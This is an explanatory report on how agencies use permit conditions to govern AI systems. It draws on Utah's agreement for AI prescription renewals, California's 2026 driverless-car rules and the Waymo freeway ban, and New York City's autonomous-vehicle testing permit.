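# Governing AI deployment through existing permits and licenses

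## What is a permit condition, and how can it govern an AI system?

A permit condition is a requirement that a person or company must meet to get, or keep, an agency's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Agencies have long used such conditions to govern construction in wetlands, discharges into rivers and the practice of medicine. They can also use them to govern artificial intelligence, because some of the things people now want AI systems to do already required permission. In California, a company needs a permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads. In Utah, a company whose software renews prescriptions would break the state's licensing law unless the state agreed not to enforce it. In both states, an agency can set conditions on the AI system itself, including where it may operate, which of its decisions a person must check, and how much its operator must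 report.

### What counts as a permit

Permits get little attention in law schools, and the US federal statute on agency procedure barely mentions them. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as anything that has six elements, whatever it is called. A statute must delegate the authority to an agency, expressly or by implication. The permitting must be an administrative act, not a legislative one. The agency must have discretion over the outcome, and courts must be able to review its decision. The result must be an affirmative grant of permission, and the permission must cover an act that a statute would otherwise prohibit.

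Delegated authority and the underlying prohibition matter most for AI. An agency cannot impose a condition without delegated authority. A motor vehicle department with power over road safety, for example, has no evident power over how a chatbot answers questions about elections. The prohibition makes conditions enforceable, because an operator that breaks them can lose its permission, after which continuing to operate is unlawful.

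Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements are a borderline case. They are contracts in which the state agrees not to enforce named rules against a company that keeps to agreed safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the health company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement functions as a permit because a statute authorizes it, the state chose to grant it, and it allows something that licensing law would otherwise forbid. Judicial review is doubtful, however, since the office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

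Permits fall between exemption and prohibition. An exempt activity needs no permission, and the agency cannot single out a qualifying project for supervision. A prohibited activity cannot be permitted at all. Everything in between is open to the agency's judgment, which is why the legal scholar Richard Epstein called permitting a "racket". Biber and Ruhl (2014) set out to answer that attack in *The Permit Power Revisited*, the longer first version of their article.

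### General and specific permits

An agency issues a general permit in advance for a whole class of activity, and anyone who meets its terms can use it. The agency negotiates a specific permit with a single applicant and tailors it to that applicant. An activity covered by a general permit is lawful until the agency withdraws its approval, while an activity that needs a specific permit is unlawful until the agency grants one.

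One general permit already applies to the construction of AI data centers. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) includes a permit for filling streams and wetlands to build commercial premises, and lists data centers for artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The project must not destroy more than half an acre of non-tidal waters, and the builder must notify the Corps before starting. If the local office does not respond within 45 days of a complete notice, the builder can in most cases go ahead. In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under its nationwide permits, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit. Corps engineers can still add conditions to a particular project, or suspend or revoke its authorization. The Corps has power over fill and structures in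 the nation's waters, so its conditions serve to protect those waters and do not govern what the data center computes.

The choice between general and specific permits shifts the regulatory burden as much as it reduces it. As the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015), an agency does most of the work for a general permit at the start. It has to study the whole class of activity before anyone uses the permit, but each use after that takes little work. A system of specific permits may be easier to set up, but for every application the agency must gather facts, negotiate terms and write a decision that a court may later examine. A general permit also requires less of applicants, who may have to send the agency only a short notice, or nothing. A specific permit can demand so much money,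 time and information that, in the Conference's judgment, the strictest ones closely resemble prohibitions.

Biber and Ruhl recommend a general permit for an activity that varies little from case to case and does little harm, individually or in total. They recommend a specific permit when cases differ widely and carry serious risk, and something in between for mixed cases. The Conference adds that an agency should lean toward specific permits when it needs detailed information or has to monitor the activity closely.

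Driverless cars and prescribing software fall on the specific side by most of these tests. A bad error can kill, one company's system may differ greatly from another's, and the agency starts out knowing far less about the system than the applicant does. That could change, since cars that run the same software in effect share one driver, and an agency that had examined several such systems might learn enough to publish standard terms for the next applicant.

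### What permits do for an agency

Every permit is a barrier to entry. Much of the cost of applying is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. A company that already holds a permit has learned the process and collected the data, so it can renew for less than a rival would spend to enter. Biber and Ruhl argued that a costly permit screens out activities whose private benefit is too small to justify the expense. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, countered that the cost should vary with the harm an activity does to others, and that a tax would do this better because a tax transfers money, while transaction costs waste it.

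The reviewer's point is weaker where the required spending produces evidence. For an ordinary light-duty driverless car, California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Those miles produce a record of how the car drives, though a small company must pay for as many of them as a large one.

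Permits also give regulators information, which may be their most valuable function for AI. An agency can learn from applications and reports what each permit holder is doing and, by combining them, what a whole industry is doing. Doctronic must tell Utah every month how many renewals its system accepted and denied, and how often the physicians who reviewed those decisions agreed with them. A regulator would have trouble getting these figures any other way.

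Specific permits let an agency tailor its demands to the applicant, the activity or the place. Biber and Ruhl think this worthwhile only when the gain in safety or benefit outweighs the extra inquiry, negotiation and possible litigation. Specific permits also make enforcement easier, because they can record who is carrying out the activity, where, and to what standard. Critics of the Corps's general permits have complained that the agency struggled to identify violations because it had so little detail on file.

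### Conditions that bear on an AI system's behavior

Before granting a permit, an agency may require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most other conditions apply after the permit is granted. The examples below come from Utah's agreement with Doctronic and from California's 2026 rules for driverless cars, which the law firm Covington summarized in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

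| Condition | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | The system may renew existing prescriptions for listed drugs but may not start new ones. | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Staged release | A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. | California DMV |
| Human review | For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
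| Escalation to a person | A patient can ask for a physician's review at any point in the process. | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Disclosure to users | The company tells patients that they are dealing with generative AI before the renewal goes further. | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Logging and incident reports | The company logs every decision point and reports any adverse health outcome it learns of. | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
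| Approval of changes | Seven kinds of change, among them a new level of automation, require a permit modification. | Covington |
| Suspension | The agency can suspend a permit, or limit a fleet's size, location or speed. | California DMV |

These conditions depend on one another. A narrow scope makes human review practical, since a physician can quickly judge the renewal of a familiar drug against known guidelines. A staged permit, which widens step by step as the holder shows results, depends on the quality of the reports the agency uses to decide when to widen it. All the evidence loses value if the company can replace the system without the agency's approval, because the agency would then be supervising software it had never assessed.

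California can limit a permit holder's fleet size, where and how fast its vehicles drive, and whether they operate in bad weather. An agency whose only sanction is to shut a company down may hesitate to use it. A targeted restriction leaves the rest of the permit in force, so the agency can act on a problem that would not justify closing the service.

### How a condition differs from other legal tools

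An agency writes permit conditions under a power that a statute has already given it, and it can revise them within that power as evidence comes in. A statute, by contrast, applies to everyone within its terms and changes only when the legislature acts again.

The line between a condition and a regulation is less clear. A regulation of general effect binds every company in a class, including those that have never asked the agency for anything, whereas a condition binds a company through the permission it holds. The federal Administrative Procedure Act reflects this difference. It treats setting conditions on a license as part of licensing, which ends in an order, while rulemaking ends in a rule. (The act uses "license" for almost any form of official permission; this report uses it to mean permission to practice a trade.) But agencies commonly issue general permits by regulation, and California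 has written its standard terms for driverless cars into regulations. For a manufacturer there, the same requirement is both a published rule and a condition of keeping its permit.

Guidance is generally informal advice, and the Administrative Conference notes that it does not legally bind even the agency that issues it. For nearly a decade, the federal road safety regulator has encouraged manufacturers of driverless cars to submit safety self-assessments. Covington reports that the regulator does not approve or comment on them, and manufacturers have tended to send high-level descriptions of their products. California, by contrast, now requires a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. The state evaluates the substance of the safety case and can refuse the permit.

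A permit condition applies before any harm occurs and even if no one is hurt, whereas a lawsuit over an injury comes afterward, when a court decides who must pay. An AI system can be subject to both. Utah's agreement, for example, protects Doctronic from certain enforcement by the state's licensing division but leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy if the system harms them.

### Which parts of alignment a condition can reach

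Alignment here means that a deployed AI system acts as its overseers and the people it affects intend. Many AI researchers instead use the word for the goals and tendencies a model acquires in training, which shape what it does in untested situations. The narrower, behavioral sense fits permits better because agencies permit activities and can monitor them.

The people who oversee an AI system and the people it affects may want different things. A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may be following its company's routing perfectly while failing the people around it. A permit condition can require the company to protect those people's interests. California lets local emergency officials declare a zone off limits to driverless cars, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. This turns a vague expectation that cars should keep out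 of the way in an emergency into a requirement with a time limit that officials can check.

Conditions can also govern oversight of the system, including who reviews its decisions, who can step in, and what records are kept. An agency can check much of this without understanding how the model works. For example, it can check whether a physician reviewed a prescription renewal and what the physician concluded.

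A permit condition cannot directly control how a model tends to behave in other uses, partly for legal reasons. Utah's agreement, for example, covers prescription renewals and expressly excludes every other service that Doctronic offers. A permit also binds its holder, which is often the deployer, the company that uses the AI system. The developer may be a different company with no permit to lose. A deployer that needs approval for changes has a reason to ask its supplier for warning before the model changes, but this gives the permit only indirect influence over the model.

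The evidence also has limits. If physicians agree with a system's decisions on all of its first 250 patients, the agency learns how the system handles similar patients when a doctor checks each case. It learns much less about how the system would handle unusual patients, or how the same model would behave with other tools and instructions. An agency could order tests designed to expose bad tendencies, but these would also show only how the model behaved during the tests, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer from that what it will do in untested settings.

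## How do California's permits control driverless cars?

A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, holds both permissions, but in November 2026 the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

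### What each agency may examine

A manufacturer applying to the DMV must describe the conditions its system can handle, such as areas, types of road and weather, which are called its operational design domain. The DMV issues a deployment permit once it has the required information and is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) leaves regulation of the driving itself to the DMV. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a company that charges for driverless rides must hold a DMV deployment permit, insure its cars and file a passenger safety plan. The plan deals with problems that a human driver would otherwise handle. It covers how passengers find the right car, how they reach a person during the ride, and what the company does if someone threatens them. These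 measures must also work for passengers with disabilities.

The commission itself approved Waymo's first plan in August 2023. Its staff review later changes, checking only whether the revised plan meets requirements the commission has already set.

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion, which opened more of Northern and Southern California to its driverless cars. Waymo could not charge for rides there until the CPUC's staff approved an updated plan, which Waymo filed on January 28, 2026. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, protested. It warned that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say. Its taxicab committee asked the CPUC to refuse the application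 outright.

The staff set these arguments aside without deciding whether they were right. Under the CPUC's procedure, a protest cannot rest on a policy objection to something the commission has already ordered. The staff referred questions about safe driving to the DMV, and questions about competition and local control to a separate rulemaking. San Diego's concern about trolley tracks was therefore a matter for the DMV, which had approved the expansion months earlier. The DMV's rules require a company to notify local authorities of the roads, dates and hours of its service, but they do not let a city veto the service.

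On May 1 the staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during a major disruption. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the staff approved the expansion on August 14, 2026.

| Waymo's request to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
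| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The 2026 review took more than three times as long as the one before it, although the staff were applying the same requirements. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo had hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in the middle of the year. Waymo caused some of the delay by waiting 68 days after the DMV's approval to file, but the staff also took three months to ask their questions. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals had written in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing blind people. Many expected the service to prevent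 crashes or help people who cannot drive. If they are right, the wait delayed improvements in safety and mobility.

### From a safety driver to paid service

The California DMV changed its part of the system on April 28, 2026, when it adopted rules that require a company to work up from one permit to the next. The 2018 rules had not required this. The DMV had issued a draft in August 2024 and, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, took comments on three versions between April 2025 and February 2026.

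A company starts by testing with a safety driver. Before these tests, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to try the cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use, and to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The driver must be ready to take over at any moment. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

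Once the company has driven enough test miles, it can apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. It must now explain how remote staff will support the cars, train local police and fire crews to deal with them, and certify that the system can detect and respond to an emergency vehicle. Both testing permits last two years.

The last step is deployment, which allows commercial service. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the company certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their stated domain. The company must also list common conditions that its system cannot reliably handle, such as snow, fog and construction zones, and describe what the car does when it meets one. A recorder must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. A deployment permit lasts until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes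 it.

| Autonomous miles a company must drive | Low-speed vehicle | Light vehicle | Heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a major change to a deployment permit | 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

California previously excluded heavy vehicles, those rated at 10,001 pounds or more, from the program. Their makers may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they submit the same reports California would have required.

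Companies would need very different amounts of time to drive these distances. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 50,000 miles a day. A newcomer with ten cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need 50 days to drive the 50,000 miles required for each phase. It is harder to determine how much 50,000 miles can prove about safety.

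A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes. Four are new automation levels, road types, areas and vehicle models. The other three are raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, dropping a listed restriction, and changing the days or hours of service. Covington pointed out that each application requires the company to drive more miles and update its safety case, so companies have to plan for the delay.

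A new version of the driving software is not on the list. If it keeps to the same roads, speeds and hours and adds no undisclosed function, the company can install it across the fleet without applying again. This makes sense for urgent repairs, which would otherwise wait for the DMV. But it also means the cars on the road may run software quite different from the version the company had when it got the permit.

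### The safety case

Since April 2026, a company has needed to submit a safety case, which was not required before, for every permit, starting with the one for testing with a safety driver.

The evidence in a safety case must address five subjects. Functional safety concerns faults, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a car's cameras work but its software cannot interpret a row of cones. The other three subjects are cybersecurity, operational safety and "artificial intelligence safety", a term the rules do not define.

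The company must also cover the 14 areas mentioned earlier, or justify leaving one out. They range from testing and maintenance to what happens after a crash. The company may, for instance, describe how its testing methods cover dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. It must give the average and maximum delay in the link between the car and the remote assistant, and explain how it tested that remote assistance still works with those delays.

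The DMV receives a comprehensive description of the safety case and a description of the evidence. It can ask for more and bring in outside experts. Some commenters complained that the requirement was broader than industry definitions of a safety case, including the one in the technical standard UL 4600. Others feared that outside experts would see trade secrets. Covington reports that the DMV rejected the complaint about breadth and said that contracts would protect confidential material.

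The DMV has kept a great deal of discretion. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so an applicant cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough. A numerical standard would give companies more certainty, but the DMV would first have to choose a number, and a company could then aim for that number and neglect dangers it does not measure.

### What companies must report

For years, the best-known data on driverless cars in California came from annual disengagement reports, in which companies testing the cars listed each time a driver or the system switched off the self-driving mode. The DMV has dropped these reports. The old rules left a large gap by not requiring companies to report crashes or disengagements once they had moved from testing to deployment, though companies sent in crash data anyway.

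Crash reports are now compulsory under every type of permit. They follow the federal format, and California will go on requiring them even if the federal government stops. Deployed fleets must also report their mileage every quarter. Beyond that, the new reports concern three kinds of event:

- A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. A company testing with safety drivers must report each time a driver took over because of one, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.
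- An immobilization is a stop in a live traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it away. The company must report how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.
- A hard-braking event is a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Companies report these only for vehicles in testing.

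The immobilization reports fill a gap in the DMV's information. Stalled cars had become common, but according to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. The hard-braking reports address a pattern of rear-end collisions, which made up 58 percent of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to one analysis cited in the paper.

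Some dangerous behavior could still escape the regular reports. For example, a driverless car might enter a closed lane, pass close to a road crew and drive out again without colliding with anything or becoming immobilized. Nor would the system have obviously malfunctioned, because it may have driven as designed. The DMV can still demand an account of such an event, but only if someone outside the company notices it first. After a credible report from another agency or the public, or after seeing something on a public platform, the DMV can send the company a notice requiring video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. If the company does not reply, the DMV can suspend its permit.

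### Emergency zones and police notices

San Francisco's emergency services had complained for years about robotaxis getting in their way, and in 2024 the legislature responded with Assembly Bill 1777, which required the DMV to give officials at the scene some control over the cars. Since July 1, 2026, a company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road. Each car must have a two-way voice link, and the company's remote staff must be able to immobilize the car or have it move as an official directs.

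When a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars there stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person.

The emergency zones, which a fleet must leave or avoid, would have solved only part of this. An official can mark out a zone with just a street address. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction to the cars, so the area may take longer to clear. A message will not move a car that has frozen, so the staffed telephone line matters more in those cases. Officials also need to prepare in advance, because a company has 30 business days to supply what they need to start sending zone messages.

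The same law also addressed traffic offenses, which had been awkward to punish because there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it as urgent.

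This arrangement relies on the company to report its own offense. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must also send a copy to the DMV, but the rules do not require this after a stop. According to the California State Assembly's paper, a notice also carries no set penalty, and the DMV has not made clear what it will do with one. A human driver who gets enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses the right to drive. A robotaxi company's notices are closer to evidence that the DMV can use if it later decides to restrict the company's permit.

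### Restricting a permit

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a violation only by suspending or revoking the permit. It can now impose targeted restrictions instead, such as shorter operating hours, fewer types of road, or a requirement to put a person back in the car.

The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it acts against a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition that creates a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be finished. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a DMV official whom the director picks, presides over the hearing.

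To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but it has no deadline to decide.

Covington, a law firm, reports that the California Teamsters union vowed to take legal action over the April rules, and that leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn or otherwise negate them. The firm also suggested that some of the in-car equipment requirements might conflict with federal vehicle standards. The legislature's own paper raised doubts about the rules for remote workers. The DMV accepts foreign driver's licenses for people who assist cars remotely, so a company can run that work from abroad, and only remote drivers of heavy vehicles have limits on their working hours. But companies that stood to gain were more positive. Aurora, which tests driverless trucks in Texas, told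 reporters for ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that it was encouraged to see a path for freight in California.

### Pony.ai and Cruise under the old rules

As of June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers since it began issuing these permits, according to the California State Assembly's paper. Both cases date from the years when the DMV could only suspend a permit or leave it alone.

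In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators later traced the crash to a tiny rounding error that could make a diagnostic check wrongly indicate that the car had lost its position. The system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai fixed the code immediately, and the federal road safety regulator accepted the fix as a sufficient remedy for the three affected cars. The DMV reinstated the permit only in late 2022, and required a safety driver. The DMV also suspended the company at another time over the drivers it had allowed to test its cars. Pony.ai regained its permission but has since left California.

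The rounding error was rare and easy to fix, and the DMV's response kept the company from testing for far longer than the repair took. But the DMV could not have known on the day of the crash how simple the cause was. The power to require safety drivers again immediately, during the investigation, would have suited the case better. The DMV reached that result a year later.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to run a paid service around the clock. That January, San Francisco's transportation authority had asked the commission to reject a similar request from Waymo, describing driverless cars that blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours. Within days of the approval, Cruise cars obstructed emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck.

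The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down over this, and it had no lesser sanction to impose. It negotiated, and Cruise agreed to cut its fleet in half. Because the cut was voluntary, it was limited to what Cruise would accept, although the threat of suspension presumably made Cruise more willing to agree.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash to the agency by pausing the video before the car dragged her. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. General Motors announced late in 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that the service would not return.

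This is not simply a case of excessive punishment, because the DMV depends on companies for nearly everything it knows about their cars. If a company conceals what one of its cars did, a smaller fleet or a lower speed limit will not solve the problem, because the DMV cannot trust the evidence it would use to set those limits. The current rules still allow the DMV to immediately suspend a company that misrepresents safety information.

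### The freeway order of November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company halted freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. Its report to the federal regulator described more than a dozen such incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The DMV has since said a restriction was also in place after the May incidents. Freeway rides began to return on July 29, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

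The repair did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

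KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The spokesperson said that Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the earlier restriction and corrective measures. The wording matches the April rules' test for restricting a permit without notice, and those rules are very probably the legal basis of the order. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local news report, says that the order applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit.

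According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV might have accepted a description of a software change in May, but by November it had seen one set of corrective measures fail, and it required proof of how the cars behave.

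Waymo replied that it was working with officials to resume freeway service and that the events on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". According to company figures reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse.

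Neither point really rebuts the DMV's finding, which concerned the likelihood of a severe injury, so the DMV did not have to wait for someone to be hurt. An average over 270 million miles, most of them presumably nowhere near a freeway work zone, is weak evidence of how the cars behave around a road crew at freeway speed. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one situation badly. A targeted restriction lets the DMV keep the cars out of that situation while allowing them to drive elsewhere.

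Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. It could also keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, ready to brake, while it collected the evidence the DMV wants. In effect, the order returned Waymo's freeway driving to the first stage of the permit system. Cruise, by contrast, lost permission to run driverless cars on any road in the state.

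The smaller sanction also made it easier to act early. The DMV issued the freeway order six days after the first November incident, before anyone had been injured. It had suspended Cruise only after a woman was badly hurt and the company's account of the crash came into doubt. The cases differ in too many ways to prove that the new powers led the DMV to act sooner. For example, nobody has accused Waymo of hiding the incursions. But an agency that can close the freeways and leave the streets open has less reason to wait for an injury. The danger is that mild sanctions become a habit, with the agency repeatedly restricting a company and readmitting it after it fixes the problem, a cycle Waymo has now been through once.

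The order took effect on November 11, but the public did not learn of it until a newspaper reported it on November 17. The rules require a manufacturer to notify the owners of affected vehicles, which does little for passengers when the company runs its own fleet.

### Why Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states

The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it did this to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

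The company has not said more than that, but some of the likely reasons are clear. If its cars misread construction closures in California, similar software could well misread them in Arizona, Florida and Texas. If a Waymo had killed a road worker in Phoenix a week after California declared the same kind of driving an imminent hazard, the company would have struggled to explain why it had carried on. A regulator's public finding makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a danger, even in places where the regulator has no power.

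It is less clear how much of the pause California caused. Waymo had also stopped freeway rides nationwide in May, when it had a recall to carry out, and it might have done the same in November without an order. The pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's own decision, and it doesn't need the DMV's approval to end it. If Waymo returned to freeways there first, drivers and road crews in those cities would rely on the company's judgment that the problem was fixed, while those in California would also have the DMV's.

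As of November 19, 2026, the California ban was still in force and freeway rides remained suspended in all five areas. The DMV had given no timeline for reviewing any evidence Waymo submits.

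## What can a city require of AI on its streets?

In most American cities, the state, not the city, decides whether a driverless car is fit to drive. But cities control many of the places where the car stops, waits and picks people up. They manage curbs and sidewalks, decide where vehicles can load, and can close a street to some kinds of traffic. Many also license taxis, and some own an airport. San Francisco, for example, restricts private cars on Market Street, its main downtown street. In August 2025 its mayor announced the next phase of service there by Waymo, Uber Black and Lyft Black, according to the mayor's office (*Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*).

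A city's influence depends partly on how the law classifies a robotaxi. In California, a company that charges for driverless rides operates as a charter carrier under a state permit, so it doesn't need a city taxi license. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses all kinds of for-hire cars. An autonomous car carrying paying passengers there would also need the commission's license, according to the city transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*.

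### New York's testing permit

In 2021, New York City created its own permit for testing autonomous cars because it had no role in the state's permit process. NYC DOT's *Notice of Adoption* explains that a company had already begun testing in the city, and that the state neither consulted the city about applications nor told it when a company won approval. The department relied on its existing power over parking and traffic, so it didn't need a new law. It published the rule in August and held a hearing the next month.

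The developer must certify that its cars will operate in New York more safely than a human driver. The certification covers the technology, the operator in the driver's seat and the safety procedures together, so a mediocre system with an alert operator might qualify. The developer also makes this judgment itself. A later demonstration is a better check, because the department supervises it and the developer must complete it safely in each part of the city where it wants to test.

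The company can test only in the areas and during the hours the department has approved, and it needs approval to add cars. As in California, a new version of the driving software doesn't need approval. The company must report any crash within four hours and regularly send data on mileage, traffic violations and each time the operator took over from the system. The department also collects the median and longest shifts that operators work, which is sensible because tired operators are worse at preventing crashes.

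In New York, the department can suspend a company's permit immediately if the company breaks a safety condition. The company then has 24 hours to stop testing and gets a hearing within two business days, compared with up to 21 days in California. The permit costs $5,000 a year, and the penalty for testing without one is $5,000 a day.

New York City opened applications for permits to test autonomous vehicles in March 2024 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases Requirements, Opens Permit Applications for Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2024). Waymo received the first permit in August 2025, which let it test up to eight cars until late September (CBS News, *Self-driving cars coming to NYC as Waymo is given green light*). The city later extended the permit to March 31, 2026. The cars could drive themselves in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in part of Brooklyn, but a specialist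 always had to be at the wheel.

Waymo reported no collisions, but its city permit expired on March 31 and the tests ended. *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (THE CITY, 2026) reported that Waymo's state permit expired on the same day. The city permit is open only to companies with state approval, so the city could not have kept the tests going by itself. Even so, some accounts treat the end of the tests as a political decision. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blamed opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions. The Transport Workers Union, which had called for the tests to stop, wrote in its *Transportation Technology Newsletter* that the city had declined to renew the permit.

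Politics still clearly mattered. A department spokesperson told THE CITY that safety was the top priority for testing, but also that "any AV policy decisions will center workers and their well-being". The city licenses close to 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, so their well-being is a serious concern. But the rule allows the department to refuse a permit only for an unsafe record, missing certifications, inadequate insurance, or failure to follow earlier permit conditions or the company's own safety and police plans. If the department refused Waymo to protect drivers' jobs, Waymo could argue that the department had no power under the rule to do so. Because the state permit lapsed too, nobody has had to settle the question.

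The tests also did little to resolve the argument about safety. Waymo drove thousands of autonomous miles in the city, submitted 10 reports and met the department more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Thousands of miles are far too few to estimate a crash rate, especially with a specialist ready to take over. Data on the takeovers might have shown where the system had trouble on New York's streets. But the rule requires the company to give that data to the department but not to the public, and Waymo declined to share its findings with THE CITY.

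The public debate therefore had to rely on other evidence. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer crashes causing injury than the city's for-hire vehicles, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Schwartz, a leading skeptic of robotaxis, still thought there were problems.

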